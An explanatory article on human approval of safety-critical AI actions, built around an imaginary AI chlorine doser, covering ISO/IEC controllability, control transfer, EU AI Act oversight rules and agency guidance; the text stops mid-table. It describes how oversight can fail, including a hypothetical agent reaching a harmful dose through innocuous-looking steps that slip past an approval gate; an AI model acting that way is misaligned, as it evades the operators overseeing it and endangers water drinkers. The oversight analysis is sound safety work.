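# Human authority over safety-critical AI actions: approval before execution, approved autonomous operation and the ISO/IEC 22989 concept of controllability

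## What does it mean for a person to authorise an AI system's action?

Human authorisation of AI actions means that an AI system proposes a change to equipment or to a person's treatment, and the change is made only after a person with the right to decide approves it. It matters most where a wrong action can injure people, such as changing a drug dose, braking a vehicle or switching a power line. Organisations can also let the system act while a person watches, or act alone within limits that people set beforehand. One installation may use all three approaches for different actions.

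An imaginary water treatment works, with invented figures, serves as an example. The works adds chlorine to kill pathogens before the water goes to homes. An AI system reads the sensors and proposes a new chlorine dose 20 times a day. On average, 1 proposal in 1,000 is hazardous, meaning the dose is high enough to harm the people who drink the water. An operator in the control room approves or refuses each proposal, and nothing reaches the dosing pump without approval. The works also has a trip, a simple protective device that can shut the pump. The trip has its own chlorine sensor and no link to the AI system.

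At twenty proposals a day, the operator reviews 7,300 a year, of which about seven are hazardous, or one every 50 days. If the errors occur independently, the chance that a 30-day month contains none is 0.999 to the power 600, or about 55%. Real errors probably cluster, for instance while a sensor is drifting, which would make the error-free periods longer.

### From prediction to action

ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is a vocabulary for the field published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines a prediction as the primary output of an AI system when it receives input data. This is broader than the everyday meaning and includes diagnosing a past power failure. Recommendations, decisions and actions can then follow as further outputs.

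At the water works the chain might run like this:

- Prediction: the chlorine level at the outlet will fall below target within the hour.
- Recommendation: raise the dose from 1.0 to 1.2 milligrams per litre.
- Decision: the dose will go up to 1.2.
- Action: the pump speeds up and more chlorine enters the water.

A person can intervene at any point before the last step, because nothing physical happens until then. If the operator intervenes between recommendation and decision, the operator chooses the dose. If the operator intervenes between decision and action, the software has already chosen the dose and the operator only releases the command. On a real screen, the operator often does both with a single click. Either way, the pump is held back by an authorisation gate, a technical barrier that stops a proposed action from executing until an authorised person approves it.

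Human-factors researchers described a similar chain long before the current generation of AI. An influential early scale by Sheridan and Verplank ranked automation in a single series of ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, instead separated acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so that designers could automate each stage to a different degree. The water works automates the first two stages completely and keeps a person involved in choosing the action. Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An operator who used to work out doses now checks doses that software has worked out, which is a different job and possibly harder to do well.

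The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a recommendation usually rests on intermediate steps the software has already taken, such as deciding which data are relevant and what follows from them. The operator who approves a dose of 1.2 milligrams may never see the sensor reading that the software discarded. Where an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it (automation bias), the EDPS treats the decision as equivalent to an automated one, even though a human formally made it. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the system is operating autonomously and to design their oversight accordingly.

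### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers commonly describe the person's position in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A human in the loop approves each action before it happens. A human on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, and can stop it. A human out of the loop plays no part during operation, because people have set an operating envelope in advance, which limits the conditions the system may act in and the outputs it may produce.

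One can quickly tell which arrangement is in force by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If the water-works operator faints with a human in the loop, the next proposal stays unapproved and the old dose continues. With a human on the loop, the new dose goes ahead and nobody is there to catch a bad one. With the human out of the loop, the fainting makes no difference, and safety depends on whether somebody chose the envelope well. A screen that shows a proposal for 60 seconds and then executes it unless the operator objects can be mistaken for approval, but it is supervision with a short deadline, because the action goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

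Supervision works only if the system is controllable, which in ISO/IEC 22989 means that a human or another external agent can intervene in its functioning. The AI Standards Hub, an online guide to AI standards, describes this intervention as a "transfer of control" between the system and the human or agent.

People can still oversee an AI system when they are out of the loop during its operation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers watch behaviour over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. If the works let its AI system set doses overnight within fixed limits, an engineer could still review a month of doses and narrow the limits. This would protect next month's customers, but the review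 would come too late to protect tonight's.

Under ISO/IEC 22989, a system is autonomous only if it can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. A doser that runs all night inside limits set by engineers does not meet this definition. In the standard's terms, it is automated, because it functions without human intervention under specified conditions, and heteronomous, because it operates under external constraint. Everyday usage of "autonomous" is looser and covers any action that nobody approved individually. The term "autonomous exception" follows this everyday usage and means a documented permission for an AI system to carry out a defined class of actions without approval of each one.

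### What an approver needs

In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in place of exams, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS cites the case as an example of symbolic human involvement.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for human oversight to be more than symbolic. The overseer needs causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (enough understanding of the situation), self-control (which a seizure, for example, would take away), and intentions that fit the role. The conditions are matters of degree, so the same exercise of oversight can be effective in one setting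 and inadequate in another. To meet them in a control room, the overseer needs information, time, competence and a working way to refuse.

Gaube and colleagues give three preconditions for monitoring, which are that the relevant cues are available, the overseer notices them, and the overseer interprets them correctly. An operator who sees only the words "raise dose to 1.2" lacks the relevant cues. If the flow rate and recent sensor faults are available only on other screens, the operator may not notice them. The EDPS's self-assessment list for EU institutions, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), asks for plain-language summaries of the system's logic or of the reasoning behind each decision, and for confidence scores beside the system's outputs.

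The EDPS checklist's items on time include a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during oversight work. Twenty proposals a day average one every 72 minutes, but the operator has much less time for each if a storm muddies the river and eight arrive within an hour, during a phone call about a burst main.

Competence also matters legally. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) explains that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A token gesture does not count as human involvement. The AEPD is writing about decisions that affect individuals, but the same test is easy to apply to the control of equipment. An operator who could not work out a sensible chlorine dose without the AI system is poorly placed to judge the dose it proposes.

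A refusal works only if a mechanism blocks the command and there is an acceptable fallback. At the water works, a refusal leaves the previous dose running, which is usually tolerable for a while. The EDPS notes that operators may also hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. In its checklist, it therefore asks employers to write the power to override into the task description and to let operators halt the whole system without risk of reprisal.

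In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on people overseeing a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link to the crash than participants who had one. This finding concerns how responsible people feel and does not show that they oversee worse. It does suggest that requiring a signature from someone who cannot refuse is a poor way to create accountability. Gaube and colleagues make a related point about oversight structures that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it.

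Human authorisation does not make up for a badly designed system. The EDPS argues that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes, its design is deficient and it should not be in production until somebody has dealt with the risks. For example, if an operator had to refuse one in five of a doser's proposals, the doser would need repair, however good the operator was.

### Functional safety

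A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people, as the failure of a car's brakes can. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024), which adopts the international standard ISO/IEC 5338 unchanged, lists health care and traffic control as areas where AI systems affect safety. It also notes that decisions based on machine learning are inherently probabilistic and not always correct. The people who approve an AI system's actions can be wrong too, so a plant that handles chlorine needs protection that works even when both the system and the approver are wrong.

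*Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a Bureau of Indian Standards document that adopts the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 unchanged, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. This is less demanding than freedom from all risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly when they are needed.

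A domestic gas boiler shows how the terms relate. The hazard is unburned gas, and the hazardous event is the flame going out while the gas keeps flowing. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, in respect of a specific hazardous event. In the boiler, a flame detector performs this function with the gas valve: it senses that the flame is out and closes the valve, which is the safe state. The process safety time is the interval between the flame going out and enough gas collecting to explode. The detector and valve together must take less time than that to stop the gas.

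The definition refers to a "specific hazardous event" because the safe state depends on both the system and the hazard. A lift with a failing motor is in a safe state when its brakes hold the car still. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent, since stopping the engines increases the danger. At the water works, a stopped dosing pump is a safe state if the danger is too much chlorine, which is the hazard the trip is there to prevent. If the danger is too little chlorine, stopping the pump sends undisinfected water to people's taps, so the works needs another safety function, perhaps one that closes the outlet.

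Functional safety engineers also rank safety measures. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, good practice is to use inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, and only then information for users. A pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose would be an example of inherently safe design, the trip would be a protective device, and a warning notice would be information for users. Human approval is harder to place. The definition of functional safety allows non-technical measures, so an operator's check could count towards reducing risk, but somebody would have to show how reliably it does so.

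The AI doser is not part of the trip, but it affects how often the trip has to act. The same text puts this in Usage Level C, and one of its examples is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. Each hazardous dose that the operator approves becomes a demand on the trip. An operator who approved everything would produce about seven demands a year, and one who caught half of the hazardous doses would produce three or four.

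Process safety time also brings out a practical difference between approving and supervising. While a proposal waits at the gate, the overdose it would cause has not begun, and the operator can take ten minutes over it. Once the system acts by itself, the clock is running from the moment the pump speeds up, and a supervisor can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the equipment to respond < process safety time.

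For an overdose, the right-hand side depends mostly on how long the water takes to reach the first customer. The last term on the left has to include dealing with the overdosed water already in the pipe, because stopping the pump does not remove it.

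## What does ISO/IEC 22989 mean by controllability?

Under clause 3.5.6 of ISO/IEC 22989, an AI system is controllable if a human or another external agent can intervene in its functioning. At the water works, for example, a supervisor who notices an overdose in time can prevent it only if the doser responds to the command to stop. The intervention must come from outside the system, so the doser re-checking its own arithmetic and lowering a dose does not count as control in this sense.

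ISO/IEC 22989 covers controllability in clause 5.15.5, "AI controllability", as one aspect of trustworthiness, alongside robustness, reliability, explainability, predictability and transparency. A system can be controllable while lacking the other properties, and even a very accurate doser may be impossible to stop.

The free preview of the vocabulary ends before both of these clauses. The fullest public account of controllability is in ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which takes its definition of the term from clause 3.5.6 of the vocabulary. The free preview of TS 8200 contains the introduction, all the definitions and the start of the overview, but only the headings of the later clauses. The full 34-page document costs 159 Swiss francs.

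### Automated, heteronomous and autonomous systems

Because the vocabulary reserves "autonomous" for systems that can change their own goal or domain of use, the term excludes most of the equipment that people call autonomous. A doser that runs overnight inside engineers' limits is only automated and heteronomous (it operates under external constraint). Two changes to it show where autonomy begins:

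- The doser also retrains itself on each week's sensor data. ISO/IEC 22989 calls this continuous learning. The goal is still the chlorine level that the engineers chose, so the doser is still not autonomous.
- The doser can drop that goal and pursue the lowest chemical bill instead, with nobody overseeing the change. This version is autonomous.

ISO/IEC 22989 defines an "AI agent" as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. The definition does not require the agent to be autonomous.

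Calling a plant controller "not autonomous" therefore does not guarantee that anyone approves its actions. If the works signs a contract that prohibits autonomous dosing and uses the ISO/IEC 22989 definition, the supplier could comply by delivering a doser that operates without approval. If the works wants a person to approve each dose, the contract has to require it explicitly.

Clause 5.13 of ISO/IEC 22989 covers autonomy, heteronomy and automation, and its Table 1 sets out levels of automation. The preview omits the table, but ISO/IEC TS 8200 places heteronomous systems on a spectrum from no external control to direct control. The daytime doser is close to the direct-control end because the operator releases every command. The overnight doser is close to the other end, but it remains heteronomous because the engineers' limits still constrain it when nobody is watching. The same software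 can hold both positions in one day, so its level depends as much on how it is being operated at the time as on the product itself.

A system can be both autonomous and controllable. For example, a system that can change its own goal might still have a working stop button. TS 8200 treats controllability as important at every level of automation, and as especially useful where the underlying technique cannot offer full explainability or verifiable behaviour.

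### States and control points

ISO/IEC TS 8200 gives two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to represent its state well enough for a controller to control it, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions, changing its state as a result. The overnight doser would fail the first condition if its screen showed only the word "running". It would fail the second if a stop command had to wait in a queue behind dosing instructions.

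The specification takes its definition of control from engineering, where control means monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output, and correcting it when the two do not match. This is a high standard for an approver to meet. An operator who does not know what the dose should be has nothing to compare the proposal with, and so does not control the doser in this sense, no matter how many proposals they review.

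A state is a stage or phase of operation. The chlorine level varies continuously, but an operator cannot have a separate response for every possible reading, so designers divide the continuous range into a few discrete states. TS 8200 recommends states that mean something to the business, last long enough for people to test and act on them, are observable by qualified people, and can be entered through defined operations. Engineers at the water works might choose these five:

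| State | What the operator sees | How the doser enters it | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | A proposal awaiting approval | The operator selects it | Yes |
| Acting within limits | The current dose and the limits | The shift manager switches it on | Yes |
| Manual | The dose that the operator has set | The operator presses "manual" | Yes |
| Doubtful reading | A warning that two sensors disagree | Software compares the sensors | No |
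| Not responding | No reply to commands | A network link fails | No |

The doubtful reading counts as unsafe even if the water turns out to be fine, because TS 8200 classes uncertain states as unsafe. The last row is what it calls an out of control state, in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions, though the doser could still be delivering the correct dose. Besides a communication failure, the specification lists resource limits and security among the possible causes.

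TS 8200 defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Functional safety engineers use the term more narrowly, for a condition in which a particular hazard cannot cause harm. Suppose the trip has shut down the pump while the AI system is not responding. The equipment is in a safe state with respect to the overdose hazard, but the AI system is still in an unsafe state under TS 8200, and the works should not restart the pump until somebody has restored control. A stable state can also be unsafe. For example, a doser stuck at a hazardous dose is stable, because stability only requires the system's parameters to stay within a tolerance for a specified period.

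A transition is a change from one state to another, and a controller's intervention can trigger one. The specification has separate headings for a transition's target, criteria, process, effects and side effects. Side effects need attention of their own. For example, moving the doser to manual has the intended effect of stopping the AI system's commands from reaching the pump. As a side effect, nothing adjusts the pump to the flow, so a pump left at a fixed speed will under-dose the water when demand rises at breakfast time.

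Interventions take place at control points, the parts of a system's interface where a controller can apply controls. A control point can be a software function, a physical switch or a subsystem that receives signals. The doser's control points might include the approve and refuse buttons, the "manual" button, the pump's isolating switch and the setting for the overnight limits. A span of control is the subset of control points on which a controller can act for a specific purpose. For stopping an overdose, the night operator's span might be the "manual" button and the isolating switch. If only the engineers can change the limits, the operator can stop an overdose but cannot prevent the doser from proposing the same dose again.

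### Transferring control

A controller takes control of the doser by taking over a set of control points, which ISO/IEC TS 8200 calls engagement. The previous controller releases them, which it calls disengagement. Together, the two make up a control transfer. A note to the definition distinguishes the transfer from any use of the control, so an operator who presses "manual" and leaves the dose at 1.2 milligrams per litre has taken control without correcting anything. If the works counts transfers to show that its operators intervene, it may be counting people who took over and changed nothing.

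According to the introduction to TS 8200, a transfer ideally takes place within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, with minimal interruption to both the AI system and the external agent. Every transfer takes some time. If the works sends out 10 cubic metres of water a minute and the operator needs six minutes to log in, find the current dose and take over, 60 cubic metres leave at the old dose. Using control also has costs, which the specification defines as the resources spent plus the external effects. For a night of manual dosing, these would include the operator's time and any water that received too little chlorine.

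In the original proposal for the specification, the ISO/IEC committee went further and argued that the burden of transferring control determines how effective controllability is in practice. This is plausible for human controllers, because an operator who expects an hour of manual work after every takeover has a reason to delay and see whether an abnormal reading returns to normal.

During a transfer of control, the operator may not know why the doser cut the dose ten minutes ago, or whether it was about to raise it again. The software may have no signal that the operator has accepted control, so it could keep adjusting the pump while the operator is also changing the dose, or stop before the operator has taken over. TS 8200 notes that an engagement can include a confirmation of the transfer, which would solve part of this problem. It also defines an atomic operation as one that is guaranteed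 to be either performed or not performed. A handover designed this way would leave either the operator or the doser in charge of the pump, with no partial transfer.

The paid part of the specification lists requirements for controllability (7.2), with a separate set for continuous learning systems, and has a clause on controllability levels (7.3). The preview includes neither the requirements nor the levels, so a buyer who has not bought the full text can learn little from a supplier's claim to have reached a given level. Learning systems probably have separate requirements because their behaviour can change after operators have learned when to step in. A doser that retrains itself every week might respond to a storm differently in June than it did in May. Clause 9 covers verification and validation.

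### Controllability without human authority

ISO/IEC 22989 is a vocabulary, so it does not require anyone to make a system controllable. A regulator or customer can require a system to meet its definition of controllability, but the definition sets no time limit and no standard of success for an intervention. A doser that takes an hour to respond to a stop command still meets the definition because a human can intervene in its functioning, even though the overdose may have reached people's taps long before it responds.

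ISO/IEC TS 8200 is more practical, but it is intended mainly as guidance. It recommends that stakeholders consider and practise controllability in any AI system that can affect users, the environment or society. The group of people whose safety it is meant to support grew as the text developed. The proposal mentioned only end-users, ISO/IEC's 2023 draft mentioned users, and the published text adds "other persons". This addition matters at the water works, because the people who drink the water never use the AI system.

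Neither document settles who should be in charge. TS 8200 describes the features that make control possible and "does not presuppose who or what is in charge of the controlling". The controller can be a human or another external agent, including software. The specification treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that implements the AI and another that implements controllability, and the second is the external agent in the ISO/IEC 22989 definition. It also allows an external agent to work out its control logic through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. A pair of machine-learning systems, one controlling the other, could therefore meet the definition with no person involved.

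The water works could have a second program watch the doser, compare each dose with its own estimate and cut the pump back when the two differ. The program can read the doser's state and the doser responds to its instructions, so both conditions are met. Yet no human has authority over the dose, and the operator might not have a screen. The program may be a good safeguard, but if a certificate described the doser as "controllable", the public still wouldn't know whether a person can refuse a dose.

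An operator can also have authority over a system that is not controllable. The operator's job description may include the power to stop the doser at any time, and the operator may be competent, rested and willing to use it, but cannot do so if the network link has failed. TS 8200 calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which is about right. The works needs a controllable system before a person can exercise authority over it, and then has to decide separately who that person is and what they may do.

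Another ISO/IEC document, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24368 on ethical and societal concerns, comes much closer to human authorisation. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation*, a 2024 study in French, describes the report's approach to human control of technology, which aims to keep important decisions subject to human review. This involves having a qualified human in the loop, for example to authorise automated decisions, and critically assessing how and when to delegate decisions to AI systems. A second program watching the doser would satisfy the definition of controllability but not this description.

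TS 8200's definition of a controller as an "authorized human or another external agent" can also cause trouble in two ways. First, it is not obvious whether "authorized" applies to the agent as well as to the human. If it applies only to the human, an intruder's program that took over the pump would be a controller. Second, the operator may not count as "external". According to a note in TS 8200, a complete system includes its equipment, software and personnel. If the works counts its operator as part of the AI system, the operator is no longer external to it. A works that uses these terms in a safety document would do well to define the system's boundary explicitly, with the operator outside it.

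### Other meanings of the word

*Quality model for AI systems* (ISO/IEC 25059, 2023) sets out characteristics for specifying and measuring the quality of AI systems, including user controllability, which concerns how well and how promptly a user can step in while a system is working. User controllability is a matter of degree and includes timing, whereas ISO/IEC 22989 defines controllability as a property that a system has or lacks. The quality model places user controllability under usability. According to ISO/IEC TS 8200, the quality model emphasises the interface, while TS 8200's own concept of controllability concerns the functions that allow control. At the water works, a "manual" button that operators cannot find would lower user controllability even if the mechanism behind it worked perfectly.

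The quality model also defines intervenability, which suits a dangerous process better than user controllability does. Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or hazard, and it depends on being able to observe the system's state and move the system from an unsafe state to a safe one. The quality model relates intervenability to clause 5.15.5 of ISO/IEC 22989, but it relates user controllability to clause 5.12, which in the published vocabulary contains examples of machine learning algorithms. The reference to clause 5.12 is probably left over from an earlier draft's numbering. A new edition may correct it, since *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) reports that a replacement for the 2023 quality model was already in draft.

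In ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, controllability is the ability to avoid a specified harm through the driver's timely reactions (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., 2026, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*). Engineers rate each hazardous event from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) and combine this rating with ratings for severity and exposure. A car with a working brake pedal can still face a C3 event, such as a sudden swerve that leaves the driver no time to react.

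The doser could likewise be fully controllable under ISO/IEC 22989 and do badly on this kind of rating. If an overdose reached the first house in four minutes and the operator needed six to take over, the operator could intervene, but too late to prevent the harm. The automotive rating also assumes an attentive driver. Shinde and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot apply directly to vehicles at the two highest levels of driving automation, which do not rely on a driver to take over. They propose extending controllability to cover the vehicle's own fallback capability and how predictable its behaviour is to others.

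Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems with inputs, has the oldest technical meaning of the four. The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced it around 1960. A system is controllable in his sense if some input can take it from any starting state to any other state in a finite time. For a linear system with n state variables, written as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu,

where x is the state and u is the input, this holds exactly when the matrix [B, AB, ..., Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n.

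A simple model of the water works has two state variables, the chlorine level in the treatment tank (x₁) and the level at the outlet (x₂). The pump adds chlorine to the tank at a rate u, some of it decays or flows away, and the outlet gradually follows the tank:

dx₁/dt = u − ax₁

dx₂/dt = b(x₁ − x₂)

Here B is the column (1, 0) and AB is the column (−a, b). Together they form a 2 × 2 matrix with determinant b, so the system is controllable whenever b is not zero, which means whenever the tank affects the outlet. The test assumes that the input can take any value, including negative ones. A chlorine pump can only add chlorine, so after an overdose the works has to wait for the level to fall or flush the water away, even if the system passes the test.

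In this model the AI doser controls the water, whereas controllability in ISO/IEC 22989 means that something else can control the doser. An engineer who reports that "the process is controllable" may mean only that the pump can reach any required chlorine level, not that anybody can stop the doser. The closest link between the two fields is TS 8200's requirement that an AI system both represent its state and accept instructions. Control theory treats observability, which is whether measurements reveal a system's state, as separate from controllability. TS 8200 combines rough counterparts of both under the name controllability.

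The word "control" causes similar confusion in management documents. ISO/IEC TS 8200 notes that the risk management standard ISO/IEC 23894 uses "control" to mean an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities that create risk. A risk register with 40 "controls", such as training courses and monthly audits, is not evidence that the doser is controllable.

### Amendments to ISO/IEC 22989

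The first edition of ISO/IEC 22989, dated July 2022, was still the published edition in June 2026, when its catalogue entry listed two amendments as projects. In July 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI) described the standard as "Current, Under Review". The same text is also a European standard, so BSI (2023) renumbered its British edition BS EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023.

The draft amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1*, concerns generative AI, and voting on it closed on 18 November 2025. The German standards body's summary mentions only added terms for generative AI, not a change to controllability. The responsible committee passed a resolution in Seoul that set 26 October 2026 as the target publication date (ISO/IEC, 2024). The catalogue entry for the European version of the amendment gives a later date, 17 March 2027.

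The committee registered ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2* as a new project on 26 October 2025. The title does not indicate what the amendment will change, so it could affect the definitions of controllability or autonomy. A contract or safety document that includes those definitions should cite the 2022 edition by date.

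## Which actions must wait for human approval, and who requires it?

No general law requires a person to approve every AI action that could injure someone. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it mostly requires that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk AI systems. It requires human confirmation before action in only one case, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. Cybersecurity agencies and Singapore's government recommend approval for a wider range of actions, but their guidance is voluntary.

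### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider (the company that supplies the system) could reasonably foresee.

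Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to implement, or do both. For example, the provider could build an authorisation gate into the chlorine doser and require the water works to have a second operator on shift during storms.

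Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

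Nothing on this list requires an action to wait for approval. A doser that changed the dose by itself could comply if the operator could reverse the change and stop the doser. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, also read the Act as permitting fully automated operation of critical infrastructure, provided that people can oversee it. But the oversight has to be effective. If an overdose could reach the first house before anyone had time to press the stop button, the supplier would struggle to argue that the button was sufficient, and requiring approval before each dose change might be the easiest way to comply.

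Point (e) also takes more than fitting a button, because stopping a pump is safe for some hazards and not for others. The supplier and the works would have to agree on what a safe halt means for each hazard.

Point (b) is probably the weakest of the five, because an operator can understand automation bias and still be subject to it. Article 14 does not specify how to check that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options from simple checklists to costly experiments.

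Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The works could therefore break the law even with a compliant doser if it assigned oversight to a trainee who was not allowed to refuse a dose.

Paragraph 5 bars a deployer from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can do great harm. According to recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The rule does not cover chlorine, drugs or power lines,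 so a works that wanted two signatures for a large dose would have to adopt such a rule itself.

### When the AI Act covers infrastructure

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists one group of these, including safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

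- its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property
- its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property

According to a recital, a system intended solely for performance optimisation, automation or convenience does not have a safety purpose. A supplier might therefore describe the doser as a tool for saving chemicals, which could keep it out of the first category. But the doser could still fall into the second category, because it can poison people if it malfunctions.

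The European Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and consulted on them until 23 June 2026, shortly before the new definition became law. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, identifies three conditions in the draft, all of which must be met. The system must be intended as a safety component, it must be for one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same doser could therefore be high-risk at a large city's works but fall outside this category at a small works without that designation, although an overdose would be just as dangerous to the people drinking the water.

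The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples from the draft guidelines. An AI pressure sensor for drinking water is in scope, and so is a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. Chemical dosing does not appear. The electricity examples are closer to the doser, but they point in different directions:

- In scope: a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns.
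- Out of scope: a system that warns the control centre of a coming outage, after which an operator decides whether to switch loads. The Commission reasons that it only adds to the operator's options, and that a false warning does not itself cause an outage.

By analogy with the outage warning, the works could argue that a doser behind an authorisation gate only makes recommendations and so is not high-risk. Human approval would then exempt the doser from the Act's human oversight requirement, and the works could later remove the gate without noticing that this changed the doser's legal status. I would not rely on that argument if I were the works' lawyer.

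 A false outage warning leaves the grid as it was, whereas a wrong dose goes into the water once the operator approves it.

The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, such as infrastructure safety components, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, and suppliers can keep selling new units of an unchanged model. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. A private works that installs a doser in 2026 and never changes its design might never come under Article 14.

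Article 14 can apply directly to an AI system that sets a drug dose as part of a medical device. For cars, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery, the EU instead writes corresponding requirements into each sector's own law.

### Guidance for industrial control systems

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors and controls physical processes, such as pumping at the water works. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is voluntary guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies. The agencies published the initial version on 3 December 2025.

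The guidance does not quite recommend approval before action. Section 4.1 calls for enough transparency to involve operators and engineers in decisions, especially about critical operations. A press release from the US National Security Agency, NSA (2025), is more direct and lists a human in the loop for critical decisions among the key mitigations. Neither document defines "critical", so each operator must decide which actions qualify.

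CISA and its partners distinguish passive AI systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which directly influence control. For passive systems, they suggest putting recommendations through a plant's existing change management process. This suits a proposal to replace a pump bearing next month, but it would be too slow for 20 dose changes a day.

The agencies warn that problems with active systems can escalate before operators notice them. Section 2.4 advises owners to limit active AI control without a human in the loop. Where an AI system updates the control logic itself, section 4.1 recommends adding points where a person can intervene, triggered by safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state. At the water works, a disagreement between two chlorine sensors could return the doser to only giving advice.

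The agencies are firmer about large language models, which generate text and can produce plausible falsehoods. According to the guidance, AI such as these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Human approval alone does not remove the problem, since false information can, as the agencies also warn, mislead the people making decisions. If a language model summarised the night's sensor log and left out a fault, the operator might approve a dangerous dose even though the model never proposed a dose.

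The guidance states that "humans are responsible for functional safety". This principle of accountability would apply even to a doser that nobody supervised. Section 3.1 adds that organisations should assign clear roles to everyone involved, including data owners, model developers and end users. The works might make the operator answerable for approving a dose and the engineer for the limits, so that the operator is not blamed for limits someone else set.

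Under Section 4.2 of the guidance, plants should add the AI system's new failure states, and ways to bypass or replace it, to their existing safety and incident procedures. The guidance also recommends thresholds for returning to conventional automation. With these measures, an operator who refuses a proposed dose has an alternative to the AI system's next proposal.

### AI agents, aircraft and nuclear weapons

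Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January 2026, covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. It recommends that organisations define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as permanently deleting records or making a payment. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain accountable for what their agents do.

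An agent can reach a harmful result through steps that each look minor. Suppose an agent at the works marks one sensor as faulty, switches to a second sensor that reads too low, and then raises the dose. If only the last step needs approval, the increase looks to the operator like a reasonable response to a low reading. The works would do better to require approval for the change of sensor as well.

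In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much authority the human keeps. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning uses three levels, each with two parts:

| EASA level | What the AI system does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the person take in information | Full |
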